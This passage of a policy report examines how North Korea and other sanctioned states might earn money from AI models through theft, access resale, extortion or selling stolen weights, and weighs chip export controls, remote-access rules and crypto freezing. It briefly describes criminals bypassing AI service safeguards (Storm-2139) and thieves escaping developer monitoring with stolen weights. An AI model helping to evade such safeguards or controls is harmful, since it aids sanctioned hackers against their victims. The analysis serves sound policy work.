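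### Does AI help weak hackers more than strong ones?

According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's September report showed that AI had removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. Google gave a similar warning the same month (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). If so, North Korea's many ordinary IT workers would gain more from AI than its few elite hackers would.

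A single French-speaking activist went after 42 European political organisations and related targets, and got into at least 14 of them. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. Before AI agents existed, campaigns on that scale would have needed a team.

Numbers on larger groups of hackers are scarce. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for misuse related to hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones in how well they organise the AI's work, and no longer in technical skill. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 560 of the accounts, about 67 percent, had used AI to write malicious software and similar tools. This figure shows what hackers ask for, but not how much the answers improved their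 hacking.

Measuring that would require comparing similar hackers with and without AI, which none of the companies has done. The nearest good evidence comes from legitimate work. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the output of novices by about a third and barely helped the most experienced. Hacking may not follow the same pattern, because if organising AI agents is now the skill that matters, strong teams may be better at that too.

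Even if weak hackers gain more in proportion, strong ones could gain more money:

extra money = yearly thefts × proportional gain

HexagonalRodent would make about $48 million a year if it kept up its best pace and could cash out everything. Doubling that would add about $48 million, slightly less than the $50 million that hackers who steal $1 billion a year would gain from a 5 percent improvement.

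The effect on weak operators could still matter for North Korea because it has so many of them. Expel suspects that HexagonalRodent's members may have started out as IT workers and moved on to malware. If AI makes it easier for other IT workers to do the same, the country could run many more small thefts without training any new hackers. These workers would still need help with laundering, as the failed theft from Munchables showed.

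Attacks are becoming more capable. In February 2026, Google had not yet seen state hackers achieve a breakthrough with AI, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google*. By November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) was describing a shift to autonomous attacks. Google's description covers criminals as well as states, and the company sells products that defend against such attacks.

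### What the companies cannot see

An AI company can see misuse only on its own services. Anthropic's September report contains no North Korean case, although Google and OpenAI both found North Korean users on their services in late 2025 or early 2026. Anthropic may be good at keeping such users out. According to Hutchins, it banned several North Korean hackers' accounts in 2025 before they could send any requests. But North Korean users may also prefer other services, or Anthropic may have missed them. Anthropic also published its most notable cases rather than a representative sample, and withheld the countries involved in the five biological cases.

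Some use is completely hidden, such as Kimsuky's use of language models on its own servers. Anthropic saw a little hidden use by accident. It says the Chinese developer DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, including those of an IT worker handling data from an agency tied to Russia's defence ministry. The worker presumably thought a Chinese model was answering. American companies would normally never learn of such requests, and there could be a great many.

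Anthropic also says that only one of its misuse cases, a distillation campaign, involved Fable or Mythos-class models. This is partly because only vetted partners could use Mythos Preview. Safeguards also seem to have worked. The Chinese developer Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking ability, gave up, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because it considered their safeguards weaker.

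Lack of need explains some of the rest, since the Russian spies and the Iranian surveillance units got much of what they wanted from weaker models. But some hackers clearly want the best models. The Russian-speaking criminals who attacked 30 AI companies were trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, and they failed after trying more than a dozen approaches.

A stolen copy of a frontier model would be worth more to a thief than the misuse reports suggest if safeguards are the main reason, because the thief would escape the developer's monitoring and filters. It would be worth less if the main reason is lack of need. Safeguards probably matter most for finding software flaws, a task where a model's ability matters a great deal. Sanctioned states seem to manage well enough at fraud, surveillance and propaganda without a frontier model.

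## How a model could be turned into money

A sanctioned state could earn money from an AI model by using it to steal or to hold jobs, selling access to it, extorting its owner, or selling the weights. Only selling the weights requires a stolen frontier model. A free model can help with theft, criminals already sell access through hijacked accounts, and a thief can extort a developer over other stolen data.

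### Using it to steal or to hold jobs

North Korea already runs two illegal businesses that a model could improve, cryptocurrency theft and the IT-worker scheme, so it would not have to find customers. Recorded Future's guess of a 20 to 30 percent gain implies an extra $200 million to $300 million a year from cryptocurrency theft. The same gain in the IT-worker scheme would add $70 million to $105 million, based on the low end of the MSMT's estimate for 2024.

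Other criminals also seem to earn more by using AI in crimes they already know how to commit. The security company Rapid7 found in *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) that criminals mostly use AI to speed up routine tasks such as writing deceptive emails, and have been slower than expected to adopt fully autonomous hacking. But the notable cases in Anthropic's September report include much more autonomous attacks. Either way, the money comes from victims and employers, and North Korea has years of practice at getting money from both.

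### Selling access

Criminals have sold access to AI models for years, and at least one of them was in a sanctioned state. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court over a network it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members collected customers' credentials exposed in public sources and used them to get into AI services, including Microsoft's own. They altered the services to bypass safeguards, then resold access with instructions for making harmful material. Many buyers made sexual images of celebrities.

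In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the defendants, who were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It did not link any of them to a government, so the case is a precedent for criminals in Iran but not for the Iranian state. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. Members then began blaming one another, and some apparently wrote to Microsoft's lawyers. One writer claimed that a single service in this trade had more than 3,500 users and might be stealing millions of dollars' worth of computing, though the writer may have wanted to get a rival into trouble.

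The market has grown since then. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reports that the identity-security company Okta found thousands of working logins for AI and other technology companies in data that criminals had stolen from 5,871 infected computers. One organisation's bill reached nearly $1 million before it discovered the fraud. Other resellers rely on free trial credits, and one of these had nearly 900 active users. Okta sells protection against this kind of fraud, but Anthropic also reports that several criminal groups now steal only AI access, which they pass to resellers through brokers.

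To earn $100 million a year, a reseller with 900 users would need about $110,000 from each, and one with 3,500 would need about $29,000. North Korea could run many such services at once, but it would compete with criminals already in the business.

Buyers also have good reason to distrust sellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 unofficial services that claim to offer the leading models without regional restrictions. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of them, and four had closed by the end of the study. The study compared the answers of 24 models sold by three of the services with those of known models, and 11 failed this identity check. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent through Google and about 37 percent through the unofficial services. Many customers were academic researchers, which suggests that demand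 extends well beyond criminals.

A state that sold access to stolen weights would lose the advantage that makes this business profitable, which is that somebody else pays for the computing. It would need its own accelerators, and North Korea has few to spare. It would also risk discovery. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a set of notes on what a thief could do with a stolen model, points out that the original developer could easily recognise its own model if a state offered it to the public.

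North Korea's hackers would probably gain more from using stolen accounts than from selling them. According to Anthropic, one criminal used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The activity appeared under the name of the key's owner.

### Extorting the owner

The clearest recent case of extortion against an AI developer involves the French company Mistral. In spring 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP put malicious code into the TanStack software packages, an attack that also led OpenAI to replace its certificates. The group then claimed to have about 450 collections of Mistral's internal code, including code for training and running models. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, it asked for no more than $25,000 from a single buyer and invited Mistral to be that buyer. It threatened to publish everything if nobody paid within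 a week.

Mistral confirmed that the hackers had compromised a system it uses to manage code, but said the affected data was not part of its core code and that its research systems were untouched. Nobody appears to have reported a payment. The low price may mean the files were not worth much, as Mistral implied. It may also mean thieves cannot get much for files that buyers cannot check.

On September 17, after the week's deadline had passed, somebody advertised Mistral source code on a criminal forum, and the company denied any new intrusion (Baba Aissa, 2026, *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*). The code looked a lot like what had leaked in May, according to *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026), so paying in May might have gained Mistral very little.

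An attack on the data supplier Mercor shows why a victim might still want to pay a ransom. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for customers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*). Meta suspended its work with the company, and a class action affecting more than 40,000 people followed (The Next Web, 2026, *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk*). No ransom demand or payment appears to be public.

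Other criminals lock a victim's models instead of threatening to publish them. The security company Sysdig found ransomware built for this purpose and estimated that rebuilding a customised model costs $75,000 to $500,000. A frontier developer presumably keeps backups of its weights, so publication would be the more serious threat.

How much a developer should be willing to pay depends on how far it trusts the thief:

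most it should pay = loss from publication × (chance of publication if it refuses − chance if it pays)

Suppose that publication of its stolen weights would cost a developer $200 million, and that paying a ransom would lower the chance of publication from 90 percent to 60 percent. Paying would reduce the developer's expected loss by $60 million, so it should pay no more than that. If the developer thought the thief would publish or resell the weights anyway, it should pay nothing.

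The Russian-speaking group that later attacked about 30 AI companies had sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for data from an earlier victim outside the AI industry, much less than $60 million. Some ransoms are far larger, though, and in 2024 the security company Zscaler reported one of $75 million, the largest then known. But an American developer that paid North Korea would probably break sanctions law, so it would have a strong reason to refuse once it suspected North Korea was the thief.

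Extortionists also make claims they may not be able to support. In November 2026 a ransomware gang listed Nvidia as a victim and started a ten-day countdown but published no stolen files or technical evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA Faces Hack Claim From the Gentlemen Ransomware Gang* (2026). A thief who really had a model's weights would have to prove it, and the proof would help the developer work out how the theft happened.

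### Why weights are harder to sell than coins

No sale of a stolen frontier model is publicly known, so any price estimate is a guess. *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* suggests that other states might pay $100 million or more for the weights, but doubts they would be worth that much, because open-weight models are only months behind.

Stolen frontier model weights would be harder to sell than stolen ether, which has many brokers and a known daily price. Few people could use the weights, since running a very large model takes several hundred thousand dollars' worth of servers. Most criminals can get what they need from a free model or a hijacked account. *The inevitable emergence of black market LLM infrastructure*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts an underground market in models without safeguards and compares it to the existing trades in weapons and malware. This is plausible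 for cheap, modified versions of free models but much less so for weights that cost millions of dollars to steal, although some criminals have tried hard to gain access to unreleased models.

The buyer must also trust the seller. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. The same is true of weights, because a buyer who can run the full file already has a copy. A buyer who only sees the model's answers may be looking at a different model, as many customers of unofficial services probably were. Sellers of hijacked accounts offer customer support and money-back guarantees to win buyers' trust, according to Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins*. Those promises are credible because the sellers want repeat business, but someone selling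 a single model doesn't have that incentive.

Even in an honest sale, the seller of model weights keeps a copy, and both seller and buyer could sell the weights again. North Korea, by contrast, gives up its ether when it pays a broker with it. Buyers who expect resale will pay less, and the price should fall further with each sale.

Selling also risks exposing the thief, because the buyer might be working with the police or might talk if caught. In August 2026 the Australian police arrested two men whom they accuse of being leading members of TeamPCP, according to Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026). Hackers in Pyongyang face little risk of arrest. But if a sale revealed the theft, the developer would strengthen its security, and Banerjee warns that a thief might get only one chance.

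A stolen model could also lose value before the thief sold it. The launderers needed about seven months to cash out the Bybit money, but ether did not become obsolete in that time. Open-weight models are about six to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, so if a thief took seven months to sell a model, buyers might by then have a free alternative that was about as good at hacking.

### If the buyer were a state

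Most of these obstacles shrink if one government sells to another. The seller needs only one buyer, and governments that already trade with each other have reasons not to cheat. Russia, for example, would not want to endanger its supply of North Korean shells. The buyer could pay in oil, air-defence equipment or technology, which would avoid both the launderers' cut and the risk that an issuer freezes the money. Neither government would gain by revealing the deal, and delivery could be quick enough to matter.

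North Korea has sold sensitive technology to governments before. It supplied ballistic missiles to Iran and Pakistan, and according to American intelligence it helped Syria build a nuclear reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007. A model's weights would be much easier to deliver than missiles or a reactor, and North Korea could keep using its own copy.

North Korea would have difficulty finding a government that would pay much for a stolen model. Banerjee assumes that only countries racing to build the most advanced AI would want to buy one. Of those, China has its own hackers and strong models, and its companies already distil American ones. Buying a stolen American model would also damage China diplomatically if it became known. Russia has more use for a better model, but its intelligence services are better placed than North Korea's to steal one. Iran could pay in oil, but it may not have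 enough accelerators to use what it bought.

China might pay much more for an unreleased model that greatly sped up AI research. Banerjee thinks such a model would be far more valuable to a thief than one already on sale, because it could help the buyer build the next model. Only a country with many accelerators could make full use of it, and its developer would presumably guard it more carefully than anything else.

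No public evidence seems to show any government bartering for stolen weights, though such a deal would be hard to detect.

### How the returns compare

The table roughly estimates what North Korea could make from each option, before laundering costs. For comparison, its ordinary cryptocurrency theft brings in about $1 billion in a typical year.

| Way to earn | Best precedent | Rough return |
|---|---|---|
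| Using a free model to steal cryptocurrency | North Korean hackers already use AI to rob programmers | $200 million to $300 million more a year |
| Using a free model in remote jobs | North Korea's IT workers already rely on AI | $70 million to $105 million more a year |
| Using a stolen frontier model to steal instead of a free one | None public | About $50 million in total, on the invented figures used earlier |
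| Selling access | Storm-2139 and the resellers that Okta studied | Probably a few million dollars a year |
| Extorting a developer | The $25,000 demand over Mistral's code | Usually little or nothing; tens of millions in a rare case |
| Selling weights | None public | Perhaps $100 million, once, if a state bought them |

The $100 million for weights looks attractive until one allows for failure:

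expected return = price × chance of stealing the weights × chance of selling them − cost of the operation

If North Korea had a one in five chance of stealing the weights and a one in four chance of then selling them for $100 million, its expected revenue would be $5 million, from an operation that might cost $10 million. To break even at that price, it would need an even chance of a sale after the theft. These odds are invented. With the same odds, a buyer willing to pay $1 billion would raise the expected revenue to $50 million.

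Ordinary theft does not depend on luck with buyers. Recorded Future cites a State Department count that North Korea stole another $400 million in the three months after the MSMT published its report in October 2025, an average of $100 million every three weeks or a little more.

North Korea would most likely make money from AI by using it in the thefts it already commits and the jobs its workers already hold, and a free model would be good enough for most of that. Iran and Russia have smaller theft operations to improve and less need for the money. A stolen model would probably be more valuable to either of them for espionage or weapons work than as a source of income.

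## Which export, sanctions and financial measures would constrain them

American sanctions already forbid almost all sales of advanced chips, cloud computing or AI services to North Korea, and most such sales to Iran. So new measures help mainly if they make an illegal deal easier to spot, raise its price or leave the buyer with less money. Governments have tried all three, and freezing stolen money has produced the clearest results.

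### Export controls on chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, requires a licence to send advanced accelerators to countries under an American arms embargo. That list includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS decides which chips count as advanced mainly by their total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each operation

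Exporting chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more requires a US licence. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800. The Titan XP cards that North Korean scientists named in a 2022 paper score about 390, so only the much broader bans on trade with North Korea cover them.

The best sign that the controls have some effect is that smuggled servers cost about 50 percent more in China than in the United States in 2025. But that premium hardly matters to a buyer who needs two servers and has stolen billions. The controls have also not stopped the trade. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025. North Korea would need 2,864 accelerators to run 5,000 AI agents, about 0.6 percent of that number.

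American policy has been uneven. In January 2026 the Trump administration stopped refusing by default to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese commercial buyers and began reviewing each application, according to Just Security. In May, BIS confirmed that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence wherever it is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an 18-month gap in enforcement may have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences, although Trump officials disagreed about whether the gap existed.

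These decisions were about China, but they also affect North Korea, because most of its overseas IT workers live in China. The more accelerators China has, the easier it should be to divert a few.

BIS can also put a company on its Entity List, which requires American suppliers to get a licence before selling to it. Listed Chinese technology companies have set up new, unlisted subsidiaries within weeks, according to Just Security. BIS wrote a rule to cover companies at least half owned by listed firms, then suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China. A sanctioned state could presumably replace its front companies at least as quickly.

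### Tracking chips after sale

Many smuggled chips pass through a lawful buyer first, so some American lawmakers want to check where chips end up. One method is to have a trusted server send a message to a chip and time the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than a known speed, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in 10 milliseconds is within 1,000 kilometres of it. That is precise enough to show that a chip sold to a company in Malaysia is not in China. It is less reliable for telling Pyongyang from Seoul, about 195 kilometres apart, unless several nearby servers time the same chip's replies.

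The Chip Security Act would require such checks by law. Congress is negotiating it as part of the annual defence bill, and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected the final text in December. The version a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department could choose among several mechanisms, including location checks and on-site audits.

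Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice, as nuclear inspections are. The objection is sound, but it matters less if the department chooses location checks. Against North Korea, the bill's bigger weakness is probably the delay before the requirement applies. If Congress passes the bill in December 2026, the requirement might not apply until late 2027, and it would do little about chips that smugglers have already moved.

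### Rented computers

The older American controls did not cover rented chips because BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. It repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed this gap on November 19, 2026, with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that rents significant computing power to companies from arms-embargoed countries. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who owns their customers. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

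The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies. BIS considers diversion a particular risk in these countries, and says it may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS will take comments until January 19, 2027, so details may change.

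The rule would affect a sanctioned state only above the threshold for "significant" computing power, which is a TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. A small team running one model on 16 H100s would use about 2 percent of that. Running 5,000 agents would take nearly four times the threshold, and training the largest Llama 3.1 model would take 21 times. The rule is therefore an obstacle to large projects. Small renters remain subject to the older sanctions, which make the sale illegal but do not specify how a provider should identify its customers.

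In January 2024, BIS proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, and to report when a customer trained a large model that could help with hacking. BIS does not appear to have finalized the rule.

Identity checks would be more practical here than for chatbots, because far fewer people rent accelerators. Suppose 10,000 customers of a cloud company rent 16 or more accelerators, and ten of them are fronts for sanctioned governments. A check that caught eight of the ten and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others would produce about 108 cases. Staff could investigate all of them, and about one in 14 would be a front. The burden would fall mainly on small cloud companies, which have fewer staff, and on honest customers in poorer countries, whose documents are harder to verify.

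It is too early to judge the November rule by its results, but the suppliers quickly halted shipments to Southeast Asia, which suggests that they take it seriously.

### The American controls on model weights

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS published a rule that put some model weights under export control for the first time. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about two and a half times what Meta used for the largest Llama 3.1 model. According to King & Spalding, a law firm, the rule excluded all open-weight models and also applied to weights produced abroad with chips made using American technology.

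The rule never took effect in practice. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with parts of it, the Trump administration said it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). It also promised a replacement. The November 2026 rule formally ended the old one and, as Morrison Foerster notes, removed the category for model weights.

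In between, the government briefly imposed a much stricter control on one company. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters story cited in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026).

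Anthropic turned the models off for everyone, including Americans, to make sure it complied with the US order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government ended the order on June 30, 18 days after it began, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.

The order would have stopped a North Korean hacker with a false account from using Fable, but only because it blocked all users. It shows that the government can act within a day when it is worried about a model, and that a nationality-based control is hard to apply to a service with very many customers.

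Neither control would do much about theft, because thieves would not apply for a licence. The developers' own security matters far more. The January 2025 rule might have helped indirectly by limiting where developers could store their weights abroad, which would have given hackers fewer places to attack, and by discouraging some foreign companies from hosting a stolen model.

### China's draft controls

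China proposed its own controls on October 16, 2026. They would cover 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in medicine and solar power. Exporters would need a licence for some and could not export others. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register before sending any of the listed technologies abroad.

荣智慧 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article, sets out when the draft would restrict a large model. Any one of these is enough:

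- The developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it, the same threshold as in the withdrawn American rule.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

On paper, the controls cover several of the strongest Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, which both have more than two trillion parameters. But China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) told journalists that the controls would not cover technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. Companies that publish new models would get licences almost automatically. The exemptions therefore cover the published versions of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but not Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which is closed.

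The draft also does not cover access through apps, websites and programming interfaces, according to Yicai (2026), a Chinese financial news service. It restricts installing an unpublished model on machines abroad. This could affect a Russian bank that wanted its own copy of a closed Chinese model, although China could grant the licence.

Two items on the list are closer to what North Korean hackers do. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of AI technology for finding software flaws. The ministry said that the malicious-code technology could do harm in the hands of non-state actors or "malicious entities", and that the controls target no particular country. Chinese officials could use these items against a company that sold such tools to Pyongyang, but China's inaction over North Korea's launderers makes that unlikely.

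### Freezing and recovering stolen money

North Korea could pay for computing power mainly with stolen cryptocurrency, and until 2026 investigators recovered very little of it. American authorities seized more than $30 million of the money stolen from Axie Infinity in 2022, and Norwegian police seized another $5.9 million.

| Theft | Value when stolen | Frozen, seized or returned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
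| Axie Infinity, March 2022 | About $620 million | At least $36 million | 6% |
| Four thefts in 2023 | About $382 million | About $15 million | 4% |
| Bybit, February 2025 | $1.46 billion | About $56 million | 4% |
| Binance, October 2026 | $6.36 billion | More than $2.9 billion | 46% |

The amount frozen after the Binance theft is slightly more than everything the MSMT says North Korea stole between January 2024 and September 2025. Speed was crucial, as Tether and Circle froze more than 60 percent of the eventual total within 40 minutes of the main sweep, and the total grew little after the first two weeks. The result may not be repeated, because it depended on how much of the money was in stablecoins. Returning frozen money to the victim also takes much longer. By December 2, Binance had recovered $28 million, about 1 percent of the amount frozen.

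Freezing reduces what North Korea can buy:

theft needed = cost of purchase ÷ [(1 − share frozen) × (1 − share lost to brokers and other costs)]

Assume that brokers and other costs take half of what is left, and use the price that Russian buyers paid for servers:

| Purchase | Cost | Theft needed if 4% is frozen | Theft needed if 46% is frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers for a small team | $540,000 | $1.1 million | $2 million |
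| Servers for 5,000 agents | $97 million | $200 million | $360 million |
| Servers for a training run like Llama's | $540 million | $1.1 billion | $2 billion |

North Korea steals about $1 billion in a typical year. If stolen money were frozen at the Binance rate, the country would need about two years of thefts to pay for a large training cluster, and about four months of thefts to pay for the servers to run thousands of agents. Freezing at that rate would make no practical difference to a small team. Better freezing would still be worthwhile because the same money pays for missiles.

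The GENIUS Act, which Congress passed in July 2025, will support faster freezing when it takes effect by January 2027. It will require issuers of dollar stablecoins to be able to freeze coins when they receive a lawful order. Critics usually object that a company with this power can freeze an innocent person's money by mistake or under political pressure. Quick temporary freezes, with a court deciding afterwards, would address most of this concern.

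### Warnings to exchanges

After a large cryptocurrency theft, the FBI publishes the thieves' wallet addresses and asks exchanges to block them. It listed 51 addresses within five days of the Bybit theft. Even so, the traceable share of the money fell. Bybit's chief executive put it at 77 percent in early March 2025, and by late April it was about 69 percent.

A warning works only if companies act on it. German police seized €34 million and the servers of one exchange service suspected of handling money stolen from Bybit, but only at the end of April, more than two months after the theft. Honest exchanges probably block listed addresses within hours, so the warnings push launderers towards brokers who charge more, though nobody seems to have measured how much more.

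### Sanctions on launderers

The US Treasury can block launderers' assets and bar Americans from doing business with them. In March 2020 it sanctioned the two Chinese men whom prosecutors had charged over the 2018 theft. It sanctioned two more brokers, in China and Hong Kong, in April 2023, and another two Chinese nationals, in the United Arab Emirates, in December 2024. The repeated additions suggest that North Korea keeps finding new brokers.

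Investigators have measured the replacement of services more closely than that of individual brokers:

- In May 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Blender, a coin-pooling service. A similar service called Sinbad appeared that October, and the tracing company Elliptic concluded that Blender's operators were probably behind it.
- American, Dutch and Finnish authorities shut Sinbad down in November 2023. By March 2024 Elliptic had seen North Korean hackers return to an older service.
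- In May 2025 Huione's online marketplace, which criminals used to find launderers, closed after the messaging company Telegram banned its channels. Elliptic found that much of its business had moved within weeks to a marketplace that Huione partly owned. Most of that business involved scams, not North Korea.

Launderers took between a few weeks and about five months to replace these services. This is a short interruption for a state that took about seven months to launder the Bybit money. An American appeals court also limited sanctions in November 2024, when it ruled that the Treasury could not sanction software that nobody owns or controls. The Treasury lifted its sanctions on the older service in March 2025.

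Sanctions are probably still worth the effort, because each interruption gives tracing companies and issuers more time to find the money, and a new service has to earn users' trust. Pressure on the Chinese banks that North Korea has used might do more, because a bank has much more to lose from American penalties than an anonymous broker. The United States has avoided penalising large Chinese banks over North Korea, presumably because China could retaliate.

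### Prosecuting the IT workers' helpers

North Korea's IT workers are mostly out of reach, but many of their helpers live in the United States. Besides the two New Jersey men, Christina Chapman of Arizona received a 102-month prison sentence in July 2025. She had kept the workers' company laptops at her home so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. The scheme brought in more than $17 million from over 300 companies. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 suspected sites like hers in 16 states.

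These prosecutions succeeded, but the scheme has continued. Chapman's $17 million, earned over about three years, is less than 5 percent of the lowest estimate of what the whole scheme made in 2024 alone. CrowdStrike counted more of these operations in March 2026 than a year earlier. Google's researchers reported in April 2025 that the workers were expanding in Europe, partly, they thought, because of indictments and stricter employment checks in the United States. The workers seem to have moved some of their effort elsewhere.

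The prosecutions could make American helpers harder to find. Without one, a worker would have more trouble getting a job at an American AI developer, where he might steal model weights. The same helpers could also supply identities for false accounts, but an account needs much less help than a job because nobody has to receive a laptop.

### Making access to AI a sanctions matter

Recorded Future argues that the MSMT already documents North Korea's hacking thoroughly but does not yet treat access to AI capability as relevant to sanctions. Recorded Future compares AI to semiconductors and missile technology, which governments have controlled for decades.

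The MSMT is well placed to do this because its members include the United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which supply many of the chip industry's most important designs, memory chips and machines. The largest cloud companies and several of the leading AI developers are American. A report on how North Korea gets accelerators would go to governments that can give orders to the suppliers. Outsiders now rely on what AI companies choose to publish and on occasional discoveries such as Genians' logs.

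The proposal would create no new legal powers, because the MSMT can only report. If "access to AI" included downloading a free model, the category would be impossible to police, and a report full of such cases would distract from the theft of money.

A narrower version makes more sense, with the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) reporting on accelerators, rented computing and accounts on restricted models such as Mythos Preview. This would probably do more to improve the evidence than to stop anyone, but it would cost little, and even a finding that North Korea has no modern accelerators would be valuable.

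### Limits on publishing models

No government measure in force stops a developer from publishing a strong model merely because North Korea might use it. Limiting new releases would most directly affect what sanctioned states can get for free, but there are serious objections to it.

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so an American ban on open-weight models would hold back American developers and leave Kimi K3.1 Pro available. China has little reason to join in. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, reported in July that Xi Jinping had signalled continued support for open source. It thinks Beijing sees the popularity of free Chinese models as a rare chance to get other countries to build on Chinese technology. But Xi also called for new laws and risk monitoring, and Trivium China thinks stronger controls on new releases are possible.

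Open models also have many honest users, including security researchers and companies that cannot send private data to an outside service. Small exchanges that could not get access to a restricted model could use a free one to check their own software. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting open models. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

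That conclusion predates models that can turn security fixes into working attacks, so the case for some limit is stronger now. A reasonable compromise would be to test models for hacking ability before release and delay only those that go well beyond what is already freely available. A delay of a few months would give companies time to repair flaws, but it would help much less if only one country adopted it.

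### Models already downloaded

None of these measures can take back an open-weight model that a sanctioned state has already downloaded. The withdrawn American rule excluded such models, and China's draft exempts them. UN sanctions cover computers but not model files. Changing a model's licence later would not stop a government that ignores licences from using it.

Hardware controls still affect how much a state can do with the model. At one byte per parameter, a model with more than two trillion parameters needs at least 26 H100s, which in practice means four servers. At the price Russian buyers paid, four servers would cost about $1.1 million. That is twice the cost of running Kimi K2, but North Korea could easily afford it.

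Defenders can also make an old model less useful by fixing the software flaws it can find. This doesn't limit its other uses, such as writing convincing messages from fake recruiters, which a downloaded model will do just as well in five years.

The table gives a judgement of how much each measure directly restricts each route. A state needs computers to run stolen or downloaded model weights, so measures that restrict chips and rented computing also limit its use of those weights.

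| Measure and status in December 2026 | Stolen weights | Open-weight models | False accounts | Smuggled chips | Rented computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls (in force) | None | None | None | Some: fewer chips at higher prices | Little |
| Chip location checks (bill in Congress) | None | None | None | Some, mostly for new chips | None |
| Remote-access rule (in force since November) | None | None | None | Some, through licences for five more countries | Strong for large users, little for small ones |
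| Identity checks on cloud customers (proposed in 2024) | None | None | None | None | Some, including small users |
| US control on closed weights (withdrawn) | Little | None | None | None | None |
| Order to Anthropic (ended in June) | None | None | Strong, but it cut off every customer | None | None |
| China's draft controls | None | None | None | None | None |
| Freezing stolen funds and warning exchanges (in use) | None | None | None | Some, for large purchases | Some, for large purchases |
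| Sanctions on launderers (in use) | None | None | None | Little | Little |
| Prosecuting IT workers' helpers (in use) | Little | None | Little | None | None |
| MSMT reporting on access to AI (proposed) | None | None | Little | Little | Little |
| Limits on new open-weight releases (not adopted) | None; would make theft more attractive | Some, for future models only | None | None | None |
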